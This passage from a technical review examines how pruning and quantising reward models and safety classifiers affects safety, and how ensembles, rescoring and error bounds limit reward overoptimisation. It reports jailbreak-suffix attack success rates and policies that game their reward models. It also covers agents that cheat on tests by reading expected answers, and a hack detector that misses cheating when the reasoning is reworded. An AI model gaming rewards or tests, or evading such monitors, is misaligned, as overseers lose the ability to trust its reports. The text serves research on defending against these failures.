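Chhabra and Khalili pruned single weights instead of whole layers. They used magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. For example, a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 with an input of size 10 scores 2, so Wanda would keep the second weight over the first, while magnitude pruning would keep the first. Wanda measures input sizes on calibration texts, which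 in this study were either refusals of harmful requests or ordinary instructions. The attacks described below add a string of characters after the request that is meant to make the model comply.

| Model and pruning method | Similarity to the original direction | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unpruned | 1 | 9% |
| Wanda, safety texts | 0.35 | 13% |
| Wanda, ordinary texts | 0.54 | 24% |
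| Magnitude | 0.34 | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, unpruned | 1 | 1% |
| Wanda, safety texts | 0.73 | 4% |
| Wanda, ordinary texts | 0.90 | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the turned direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantised ones. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. In both models, calibrating on safety texts turned the direction further than calibrating on ordinary texts, yet attacks succeeded less often. They also give no attack results for the quantised versions. The table does support the practical point that pruning did less damage to safety when the calibration texts were about safety.

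Kadadekar's results also weaken the explanation. In every quantised version he checked for this, including those that had stopped refusing, the direction kept a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. Suppose harmful requests used to move the hidden state 4 units along the refusal direction, and the model refuses at 3 units or more. If quantisation halves the movement to 2 units, the model complies even though the direction is unchanged. Nobody has yet tested whether the movement shrank in the versions that stopped refusing.

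Pruning also did worst in an older comparison, which tested image classifiers on photographs unlike those in their training data. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) found that 8-bit quantised networks did best, followed by distilled ones. A network pruned from 11.2 million parameters to 4.5 million had an accuracy of 66.2% on the unfamiliar photographs, while a much deeper network pruned to the same size had 20.1%. If language models behave similarly, a developer who wants a very small reward model would do better to distil into a small network than to prune a large one. That would matter particularly in reinforcement learning, where the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data.

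### Repairing the damage

Chen and colleagues' repair, Q-resafe, uses the original model as a teacher. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the quantised one learns to prefer the original's answers to its own. Training updates only the weights that most affect the answers' probabilities. For Llama 2 at 4 bits, updating 60% of the weights cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%, and updating 20% cut it to 13.9%. Training on the same kind of answer pairs without selecting weights cut the rate to 2.4% but took about three times as long, so most of the safety gain seems to come from the pairs, while selecting weights mainly saves time.

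A quantised reward model would be easier to repair in this way than a chat model, because it can directly copy the original's numerical scores. The margin loss from *RM-Distiller* would be suitable, with the 16-bit version as the teacher and safety comparisons as the data. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

Al Hakim and colleagues instead keep the weights most important to fairness and safety at 16 bits. Their main experiments protect 60% of the weights, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. This saves 30% of the memory, compared with 75% if every weight were stored at 4 bits. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. With 20% protected, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer harmful requests than the original, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell by 2.7 points. With 60% protected, safe responses in Korean rose from 15.2% in the original to 66.1%, which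 suggests that the method changed the model's behaviour and did not merely preserve it.

Safety can also enter the quantisation objective itself. Standard methods try to reproduce the original's outputs. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a term that pushes the quantised model away from the raw language model it had been before safety training:

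loss = distance from the trained model − 0.75 × distance from the raw model

The second distance covers only the words on which the two models disagree most. On a multiple-choice safety test, training had raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 50.3% to 62.6%. With weights and activations at 4 bits, the model scored 57.5% under the best standard method, losing about two fifths of that gain, and 60.1% under the new objective, losing a fifth. General accuracy fell from 68.0% to 65.3% with the standard method and 65.5% with the new objective. The model compressed with the new objective was slightly worse at predicting text, so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked the less safe model.

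### From refusing to scoring

The successes and failures differ most in what the developers optimised for. Meta trained its compressed classifier on safety labels, at the precision it would run at, with a larger safety classifier as teacher, and then measured safety. Off-the-shelf conversion tries to reproduce outputs on general text, and the developer often measures only general quality. This difference could explain the results, including why retraining on harmless chat failed, but no experiment isolates it. Meta did not publish results for its classifier compressed with AWQ or GPTQ without retraining.

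The size of the losses in refusal probably does not carry over to reward models. Whether a chat model refuses depends largely on the first few words it writes, so changing one word can alter the whole answer. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores an answer that is already finished. Refusal also depends on a threshold, whereas best-of-n selection depends only on how scores compare, so its choices stay the same if compression shrinks all the margins by the same factor. A run-time filter that blocks everything with a risk score above 3 does depend on a threshold, so it would let through a harmful text whose score drops from 4 to 2 after compression.

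Compression can also affect refusal and safety judgment differently. In Al Hakim and colleagues' study, quantising Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ raised its rate of harmful answers in one test only slightly, from 6.1% to 6.7%. But its accuracy on SafetyBench, where a model picks the safe option from a list, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. The model may simply have lost the ability to choose among lettered options. Even so, a developer who tested only its refusals would not have known that it could no longer serve as a judge.

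The finding that good average quality does not guarantee safety does carry over to reward models, since the distilled student scored 93.3 on easy chat but 69.3 on safety. Developers can check safety directly by scoring safety pairs with the original and the compressed version in every language they serve. As in RewardBench, the pairs should cover both harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming words. If compression reversed the model's preferences on these pairs, it would teach a policy to comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Some of the harmful answers should be polite and well formatted and some of the refusals curt, because style misled the distilled student most.

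## Using the saved compute to make rewards more robust

Reward models that need less compute could also make training safer. Five reward models with 1.6 billion parameters each need about as many operations per token as one with 8 billion, and a bad answer may get a high score only if all five overrate it. Alternatively, a developer could keep one small reward model and use the saved compute for frequent checks by a stronger one. Either plan helps only if the extra models make different mistakes and developers use the saved compute to run them.

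The reward models in an ensemble have to come from separate training runs, because quantised copies of a single model inherit all its mistakes and differ at most in their rounding errors. Quantisation saves memory rather than operations. Three 8-billion-parameter models in NVFP4 fit into the 16 GB that one takes up at 16 bits, but scoring an answer with all three takes three times as many operations.

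### Five members and three ways to combine them

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are merged into one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate.

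They compared three rules for combining the scores. One takes the mean. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. The uncertainty-weighted rule takes

mean − λ × variance

where the variance measures how much the members disagree and λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose all five members give a good answer a score of 2, while a bad answer deserves 0.

| Mistake on the bad answer | Its five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
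|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it by 6 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| One member overrates it by 15 | 15, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | −15 |
| All five overrate it by 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When one ensemble member is wrong by 6, every rule still ranks the good answer higher. When it is wrong by 15, it raises the bad answer's mean score above 2, and only the two conservative rules still rank the good answer higher. When all five members are wrong together, every rule ranks the bad answer higher.

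In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward by about 30% over single models when labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Overoptimisation did not occur with the conservative rules, but it did occur with the mean when labels were noisy. In PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation without stopping it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it while barely lowering the gold reward, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five.

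Ensembles still helped when their members were larger. With noisy labels, policies trained by PPO on uncertainty-weighted ensembles won 59% of comparisons against policies trained on a single reward model when each model had 7 million parameters, and 63% when each had 44 million or 1.3 billion. But each ensemble took five times as much compute to run as the single model, so these results don't show that five small reward models are better than one large one that uses the same compute.

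Coste and colleagues also found that validation loss did not predict which reward models would be overoptimised. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss resisted overoptimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did not. This counts against the weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that equal validation loss means equal robustness. It is also a reason to keep several ensemble members, since a developer cannot identify the safest one by its loss.

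### Mistakes that all members share

The value of an ensemble depends on how often its members are wrong about the same answer. If a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000, like model B earlier, using it alone in best-of-1,000 picks an overrated answer 63% of the time. With five such models, independent mistakes and the worst-case rule, the chance that all five overrate the same answer is about one in a trillion. If all five share a tenth of their overrated answers, the chance is 10%. If they overrate exactly the same answers, the chance is 63% again, and the ensemble uses five times as much compute as a single model.

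Ordinary random errors follow a similar pattern. If k members each have error variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a gold-reward variance of 1 and σ² = 0.25, a single model's best-of-16 gain is 1.58, as before. An ensemble of five models with independent errors raises the gain to 1.72, close to the 1.77 of a perfect scorer. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the ensemble reaches only 1.61, and adding more models doesn't change that figure to two decimal places.

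*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a more general result for policies that optimise perfectly under a KL penalty. The gold reward from training on the mean score of n members approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the remaining gap can take four times as many members. The limit is the best achievable gold reward only if the members' errors average out to zero. If they share a bias, the policy converges to one that optimises the biased average.

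In practice, reward models do share biases. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 networks from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, then trained five reward models from each network for each task. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged under optimisation. For Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overestimate each other's top-scoring answers.

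Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs were therefore more useful. When such an ensemble, with members of 3 billion parameters, was used to choose summaries of Reddit posts, its choices beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single model. In reinforcement learning, evaluation with a larger model showed overoptimisation of ensembles from different pretraining runs only when their members had 220 million parameters, the smallest size used.

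Even the varied ensembles failed to prevent some reward hacks. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their disagreement can be low where their scores are least reliable.

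Eisenstein and colleagues are more negative about ensembles than Coste and colleagues. One possible reason is that Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the training pairs and to grade the policies. If that model gave long answers higher scores and all five ensemble members learned to do the same from its labels, the grading would have counted long answers as good rather than as reward hacking.

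Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to reducing many human values to one score, which gives very different answers the same reward. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons would probably miss many of the same differences between answers.

### Sharing a backbone

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes three ensemble designs. The members can be separate networks, share one network and differ only in their linear heads, or share one network and each add a small low-rank adapter of the kind used in TinyRM. Separate heads add almost no computation, because the network processes the text once for all of them. Adapters save memory, since five adapters of 20 million parameters each add only 0.2 GB to an 8-billion-parameter network. They don't save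 computation, because each adapter changes the hidden states, so each member needs its own pass over the text.

Sharing a network makes an ensemble less diverse, because all its members use the same features and miss any that the network lacks. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary adapters were too alike for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. To make them more diverse, it adds a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters' weight changes to be linearly independent.

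*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared ensembles of heads and of adapters with two other ways to estimate uncertainty, and none was consistently best. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads on a frozen network worked much better if that network was already a reward model rather than a general language model. The study measured accuracy and calibration but did not train any policies.

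### Folding several models into one

Weight averaging avoids the extra compute needed to run an ensemble. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and averaged their weights to make one model. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, the merged model uses 0.3. This works because models fine-tuned from the same network, unlike networks trained from scratch, stay close enough that averaging their weights also gives a good reward model.

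A simplified two-layer model suggests how merging reward models, which averages their weights, differs from averaging their scores. If a fraction p of the training runs learns to use a feature, averaging scores multiplies the feature's effect by p, while averaging weights multiplies it by p². A quirk learned in one run out of five therefore keeps 0.2 of its effect when scores are averaged and 0.04 when weights are averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps its full effect under both methods, even if it is a mistake such as a preference for long answers.

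In the summarisation experiments, a policy trained on a merged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single model. The two reward models take the same compute to run, but the merged one takes several times as much to train. The language model that had labelled the training pairs also judged these comparisons, so they cannot reveal mistakes in its labels. Merging delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and going from six models to ten delayed it further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues also found that merging worked better than averaging the models' scores, but they tested averaging with only two models.

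Merging reward models is attractive for a developer who wants to compress, because the merged model only needs to be quantised once and takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. But the models must share pretraining, which led ensemble members to make similar mistakes in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Rescoring a few answers with a larger model

In two-stage scoring, a small reward model scores every answer and a large one rescores a selected few. If the small model uses a fraction s of the large model's compute per answer and the large model rescores a share q of the answers, the total compute is (s + q) times that of using the large model for every answer. For models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, s is 0.075, so rescoring 5% of answers brings the total to an eighth. For the 1,000-token texts used earlier, the average falls from 16 trillion operations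 to 2 trillion. Memory use does not fall, because the developer has to store both models.

The choice of which 5% to rescore determines which errors survive.

| Answers rescored | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Those the small model is unsure about | Near-ties, including most flips from quantisation | Bad answers that the small model confidently overrates |
| Those with the highest scores | Overrated answers that best-of-n would return | Good answers that the small model scores too low |
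| A random draw | A change in the average error, or a hack that has become common | Most individual rare errors |

Rescoring uncertain answers is well suited to correcting quantisation errors, since most flips in the Clef experiments came from questions on which the original model was already uncertain. But it is a poor defence against reward hacking, because a policy gains most from answers that the small model scores highly and with high confidence. *RewardUQ* found that small reward models were uncertain more often than large ones, but slightly overconfident when they were certain.

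Rescoring the top 5% works well for model B. In best-of-1,000, it covers 50 answers, which will normally include any overrated one. In best-of-16, 5% is less than one answer per prompt, so the large model can check only some of the winners. A random 5% would catch a single overrated answer only one time in 20. But if training has made the hack appear in a tenth of all answers, a random check of 50 will include at least one example 99.5% of the time. A developer could split the budget between the rules, though none of them finds a mistake that the large model also makes.

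In reinforcement learning, the two models' scores must also be on the same scale. If the large model scores everything 2 points higher than the small one, training will favour the answers the large model rescored, whether or not they are better.

Developers can also use a large reward model to test a smaller one before training starts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that scores for the starting policy's answers are enough to predict the gold reward after ideal training. The prediction is an average of the gold scores, with each answer weighted by e^(proxy score/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose three equally likely answers have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and gold scores of 0, 1 and −1. The average gold score starts at 0. It is predicted to fall to −0.42 with λ = 1 and to −0.07 with λ = 5, so training with this reward model would do more harm under the weaker penalty.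 In their experiments, about 1,000 answers per prompt usually gave a stable estimate. The method cannot detect errors too rare to appear in the sample.

### A hack detector with 14 million parameters

Some checks can need even less compute. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a 14-million-parameter network on a laptop to recognise when an AI agent had cheated on a command-line task, for example by reading the expected answers out of the test program. The system classifies whole transcripts rather than serving as a reward model. The network maps each transcript to a point on a sphere, with cheating and honest transcripts far apart, and a linear classifier then separates them.

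On 690 test transcripts, the detector caught 83% of the cheating at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. On the 442 transcripts that GPT-5.4 also judged, the detector caught 91% at the same false-alarm rate, and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that the detector costs between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-5.4, comparing a commercial model's list price with the cost of household electricity.

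The detector would make a good first stage. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, it flags 83 of them along with 495 honest ones. A large judge then reads 578 transcripts instead of 10,000, but it can't catch the 17 cheating transcripts that the detector missed.

The detector relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Without that text, it caught only 9% of the cheating, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. When another language model reworded the reasoning in 30 flagged transcripts, the detector missed seven. Changing one token in an artificial sequence raised the detector's estimated probability of cheating from 0.3% to 88%. All the transcripts came from three agent models, so its accuracy on others is unknown. Belenky and colleagues propose training a larger version to resist small changes in its input, much like the adversarial training of reward models described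 earlier.

Using this detector as a penalty in training might teach the policy to reword its reasoning. Like the self-internalisation gap, the detector is safer as a monitor outside the reward.

### Where the savings go

Developers often have enough compute to run several reward models without compressing any. When scoring takes 5% of the time in reinforcement learning, running five full-size reward models one after another makes training 20% longer. When scoring takes 13%, the top of the range that Gao, Zhao and colleagues measured, training takes 52% longer. Memory is the tighter limit. Five 8-billion-parameter reward models take up 80 GB at 16 bits and about 22.5 GB in NVFP4, so an ensemble may fit on one GPU only if it is quantised.

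However, developers who switch to a cheaper reward model may not spend the savings on checks. They can instead use the freed memory for larger batches and the saved money for more answers per prompt. *Rufus-Air* put resources into both answers and checks, using a cheaper judge for training and a stronger one for the final evaluation. Using the savings only to generate more answers increases the optimisation pressure on a reward model that may already be weaker. For instance, the answers Model B picks get worse on average beyond about 65 samples.

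## When a safety guarantee survives compression

Developers who compress a reward model may have safety evidence only for the original. Whether that evidence still applies depends on the kind of evidence and on how strongly they optimise a policy against the compressed model's scores.

### What a guarantee can mean

The weakest guarantee is a measured error rate. If a reward model ranks 3,000 safety pairs without a mistake, the developer can be 95% confident that it misranks fewer than 0.1% of pairs like these. But training uses far more answers than any test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a GRPO run with 512 prompts per batch, eight answers per prompt and 100,000 batches, in which the reward model scores about 400 million answers. If 0.1% of those scores are badly wrong, the run contains about 400,000 bad scores. The error rate may also rise as the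 policy changes.

Showing that a compressed reward model agrees with the original is different from showing that its rankings are correct. The compressed model could rank 98% of test pairs the same way as the original and still repeat the original's mistakes. The result also applies only to answers like those in the test.

The strongest guarantee is a bound that holds for every answer a policy might generate, for example that compression changes no score by more than 0.05. Training the policy cannot weaken such a bound, because it changes only which answers the policy generates.

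### The argument for a swap

The usual argument for replacing a reward model with its compressed version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The original was safe to optimise against.
2. The compressed version agrees with the original on tests.
3. The compressed version is therefore safe to optimise against too.

The first premise is doubtful for any large reward model. In the overoptimisation experiments described earlier, gold reward fell even with uncompressed reward models once optimisation went far enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable idealised agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy reward, unless that reward carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. (These bits are unrelated to the 4-bit or 16-bit precision of weights.) The paper also proves that for any amount of information,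 some proxy reward improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The first premise can therefore be true only in a narrower form, such as "safe for this policy, on these prompts, up to a KL divergence of 10".

Even if the second premise is true, it may not be enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The theorem shows that, on a large enough set of policies, a proxy that doesn't score every policy equally is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. If the original reward model is treated as the true reward, almost any rounding breaks this condition, so some change of policy will raise the compressed model's reward while lowering the original's.

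That loss may be tiny, since the theorem does not address its size. The result also requires a continuous range of policies, as in training. For a finite set of policies, a second theorem shows that unhackable proxies with a different ordering usually exist. Using a compressed reward model to choose among ten finished policies can therefore be safe even if training against it is not.

Outsiders can check the argument only if they know which reward model a developer used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that production systems score answers during training with reward models in INT8 or FP8, but it names no developer. By contrast, *Rufus-Air* reports the sizes of its reward model and its training judge, and OpenAI has published the size and precision of the GPT-OSS models that other researchers use as judges. For a safety assessment, it would also help to know whether the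 developer tested the reward model before or after converting it to lower precision.

### If no score changes by more than ε

Suppose the original and compressed scores differ by at most ε on every answer. Write J(π) for the original objective, which is the average original score of policy π minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting policy. Write J′(π) for the same objective with compressed scores. The KL term is the same in both, so J and J′ differ by at most ε for any policy. If π₀ is the best policy for J and π₁ the best for J′, then

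J(π₁) ≥ J′(π₁) − ε ≥ J′(π₀) − ε ≥ J(π₀) − 2ε

The middle step holds because no policy beats π₁ on J′. With ε = 0.05, a developer who trains against the compressed model loses at most 0.1 on the original objective. A constant offset does not count towards ε. If every compressed score is between 0.30 and 0.40 too high, subtracting 0.35 from all of them gives ε = 0.05. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. The answer the compressed model picks scores, on the original model, at most 2ε below the best of the n samples.

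*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves a limit on the loss based on the squared error, which here gives ε²/λ. This is tighter than the 2ε limit whenever ε is less than 2λ. With λ = 0.1, the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.025 when ε = 0.05, and from 0.02 to 0.001 when ε = 0.01. A developer who weakens the KL penalty lowers λ, which raises ε²/λ and so weakens this guarantee.

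Both limits measure the loss using the original reward model's scores, so they don't cover that model's own mistakes. They also assume that training finds the best policy for the compressed model's reward.

The larger difficulty is knowing ε. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,086 possible 800-token answers, too many to score with both models. If the two models' scores differ by no more than 0.05 on a sample of 3,000 answers, up to 0.1% of similar answers could still have differences of any size. Best-of-1,000 would often include such answers, as with model B.

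### Certifying a quantised network

Mathematical certification avoids sampling by calculating the largest error that could occur. These methods apply in principle to a quantised network, because it is still a fixed function, but the limits they give can be very loose. Suppose a layer adds up 4,096 products, each input has size 1, and rounding changes each weight by up to 0.001. If the rounding errors are random, they mostly cancel and leave an error of about 0.04. A certified limit must cover the case where they all point the same way, which gives 4.1. Later layers may amplify the error, and if each of 32 layers can double it, the limit grows by a factor of four billion, even if no real text produces an error close to that.

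Certificates are more practical for a small set of texts. For a text classifier, a certificate typically covers one text and a defined set of variants, such as every version with a few words replaced by synonyms. If one word in an 800-word answer can be replaced with any of ten synonyms, there are 8,000 variants, and a developer can score them all. With two replacements there are about 32 million, so calculating a limit becomes more attractive than scoring every variant.

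This kind of certificate can survive compression if its margin is more than twice the largest change in any score. Suppose the original model scores a good answer at least 0.5 above every variant of a bad one, and quantisation changes none of these scores by more than 0.2. The good answer still scores at least 0.1 higher, so the guarantee holds without a new proof. However, it covers only those variants, and a policy in training can produce answers that aren't among them.

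### If only the average difference is known

A developer can easily estimate the average absolute difference between the original and compressed reward models' scores on the starting policy's answers. Best-of-n sampling can multiply this average by up to n, because it picks from n samples and so makes no answer more than n times as likely. At n = 100, an average difference of 0.01 could become as large as 1.

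How close it comes to 1 depends on how the differences are spread. In each row below, the average starts at 0.01, and the compressed model ranks the affected answers above all others.

| Share of answers affected | Difference on those answers | Root-mean-square difference | Average difference after best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
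| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 0.995 |

The same average difference can therefore be harmless or cause serious harm. The root-mean-square difference separates the four cases better because squaring gives large differences more weight. A developer comparing two versions of a reward model should report the root-mean-square difference and the largest differences found.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on regret that depends on the root-mean-square error, e. Regret is how far the chosen answers fall short of those from a good reference policy. For best-of-n, the limit has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as e√n, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. Leaving out constant factors, with e = 0.01 the second part is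 about 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000.

They also proved that this growth is sometimes unavoidable for best-of-n. In some cases, the reward model has a small error on the starting policy's answers, but the regret still grows about as fast as the limit allows. Ordinary reward-model training aims for low error on those answers, but achieving it does not guarantee low regret after selection.

A different selection rule can remove the dependence on n. Huang and colleagues propose a method that sets a cutoff and returns each answer above it with a probability proportional to how far the answer's score exceeds the cutoff. The method never puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, so additional samples don't push its regret above a fixed limit. Apart from constant factors, no method can do better with the same information. The remaining regret is still proportional to e, and is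 larger when the starting policy rarely writes good answers.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* about soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random but favours those with high scores. Their limit for ordinary best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer, while their limit for the soft version depends on a measure between the mean squared error and the largest error. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n with a weak reward model, and the soft version reduced the damage. The weak reward model had 7 billion parameters and the strong one 8 billion, so the test shows an effect of quality rather than size.

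### If the differences have a known maximum

Reinforcement learning has no n, so a limit for it has to use the KL divergence instead. Suppose the two models' scores never differ by more than B. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that if two policies have a KL divergence of K, the probability they give to any set of answers differs by at most √(K/2). Each unit of probability that moves to other answers can add at most B to the average difference, so

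average difference after optimisation ≤ average difference before + B√(K/2)

Aminian and colleagues use the same inequality to limit how much the true reward can rise.

The difference between the two models' scores may have no maximum B. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that most reward models produce their scores with a linear layer, which sets no upper or lower limit. A developer can ensure that a maximum exists by clipping both models' scores to a fixed range. If that range is 0 to 1, B is at most 1. Without a maximum, a policy may be able to reach outputs where the scores differ greatly, at almost no KL divergence, as Kwa and colleagues showed for heavy-tailed errors.

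The next table compares the two limits for best-of-n when the average difference starts at 0.01 and B is 1.

| n | KL divergence | Limit from multiplying by n | Limit from the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1 | 1.35 |

The KL column uses the formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh proved that it is an upper bound on the KL divergence under fairly general conditions. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 while the formula grows without limit. The calculation needs only an upper bound, but using one can make the result look worse than it is.

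Even with the exact KL divergence, K, the limit is informative only when K is small. It is 0.11 at K = 0.02, but at K = 2 it exceeds 1, the largest difference possible. For an 800-token answer, K = 2 averages 0.0025 per token. Reinforcement learning often produces a much larger divergence, so this guarantee is useful only for very light training.

These limits apply to the worst case, which actual training may never reach. The theorem by Shang and colleagues about wrongly scored but improbable answers is one reason for optimism. But quantisation slightly changes nearly every score, including those of common answers, so a developer would have to combine the theorem with a limit on these small changes.

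### Where to look for disagreements

October 2026 brought a result that bears directly on which answers a developer should test. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied training against a cheap score when a better one is too expensive to use throughout. For a policy that training has fully optimised, they proved that

regret ≤ (1/2λ) × coverage × variance of the difference between the two scores

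The variance is calculated from a sample of test answers. Coverage is the largest factor by which a trained policy could make any answer more likely than it is in that sample. The trained policies include those optimised for either score or any mixture of the two. With λ = 0.1, a variance of 0.0001 and a coverage of 2, the regret is at most 0.001. If the test answers come from the starting policy and training makes some answers 1,000 times as likely, the same variance allows a regret of up to 0.5.

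In their worked example, a policy writes good answers 99.9% of the time and bad ones 0.1% of the time. The better score gives good answers 0 and bad ones −1, but the cheap score gives bad ones +1. On the starting policy's answers, the two scores differ by only 0.002 on average. After training against the cheap score with a KL penalty of weight λ = 1, the share of bad answers is only 0.27%. With λ = 0.2 it is 13%, and with λ = 0.1 it is 96%. A developer who tested the swap under a strong penalty and then weakened it would have had almost no warning of this increase.

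Now suppose there are 100 different bad answers, all equally likely, and the developer corrects the weaker score on every answer that the better score has checked. With λ = 0.1, if the developer checks 71,000 of the starting policy's answers, there is still at least a 95% probability that at least 73% of the trained policy's answers will be bad. About 1,540 checks are enough if the answers come from a different sample, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call the envelope. To draw it, they train a policy against the weaker score, sample its answers and give extra weight to the less likely ones.

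The example exaggerates the gap because its corrections apply only to the exact answers checked, whereas a real correction, such as retraining the reward model or rewriting a judge's rubric, would also affect similar answers. But the gap also appeared in experiments with clinical notes and a sycophancy task, where corrections based on envelope samples reduced reward hacking and corrections based on the starting policy's answers did not. The method assumes that the better score lies within a certain distance of the proxy score, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers usually cannot verify.

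The method suits compression unusually well. The better score normally comes from a doctor or another expert, but here it comes from the original reward model, which the developer can run on as many answers as the compute budget allows. The check would cover only the damage from compression, though.

### Evidence that would justify a swap

No bound covers a large reward model under strong optimisation, so a developer has to justify a swap with measurements. The easiest is to compare flip rates with a noise floor, the rate of flips that occur without any compression. The Clef experiments showed that restarts and changes of serving program contribute to this floor, and the choice of calibration data does too. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a sentiment classifier to 8 bits with several standard tools. One conversion of the image classifier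 ResNet 50 changed 4.07% of its decisions, while accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. Two conversions with the same tool but different calibration images disagreed on 3.44% of decisions. A developer should therefore quantise a reward model at least twice, with different calibration texts, before judging a method.

Rane also found a small test set that reveals flips quickly. From 2,000 spare training images, he took the 200 on which the original model's first and second choices were closest. One 8-bit version of ResNet 50 changed 51 of these decisions, compared with 10 in a random set of 200. Across all the models, testing on the closest images detected every conversion that changed at least 0.5% of decisions and gave no false positives on exact conversions. For a reward model, the equivalent test set would be the pairs with the smallest margins.

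A test set of answer pairs that the original reward model scored almost equally is good for detecting change but poor for measuring harm, because swapping two nearly equal answers usually matters little. Nearly every 4-bit reward model would probably fail a rule that forbids any flip on this set. A second set should contain pairs with large margins, where a flip would be alarming. Rane's results support using both sets, because in the two image classifiers that 8-bit conversion damaged most, it also flipped decisions that had not been close.

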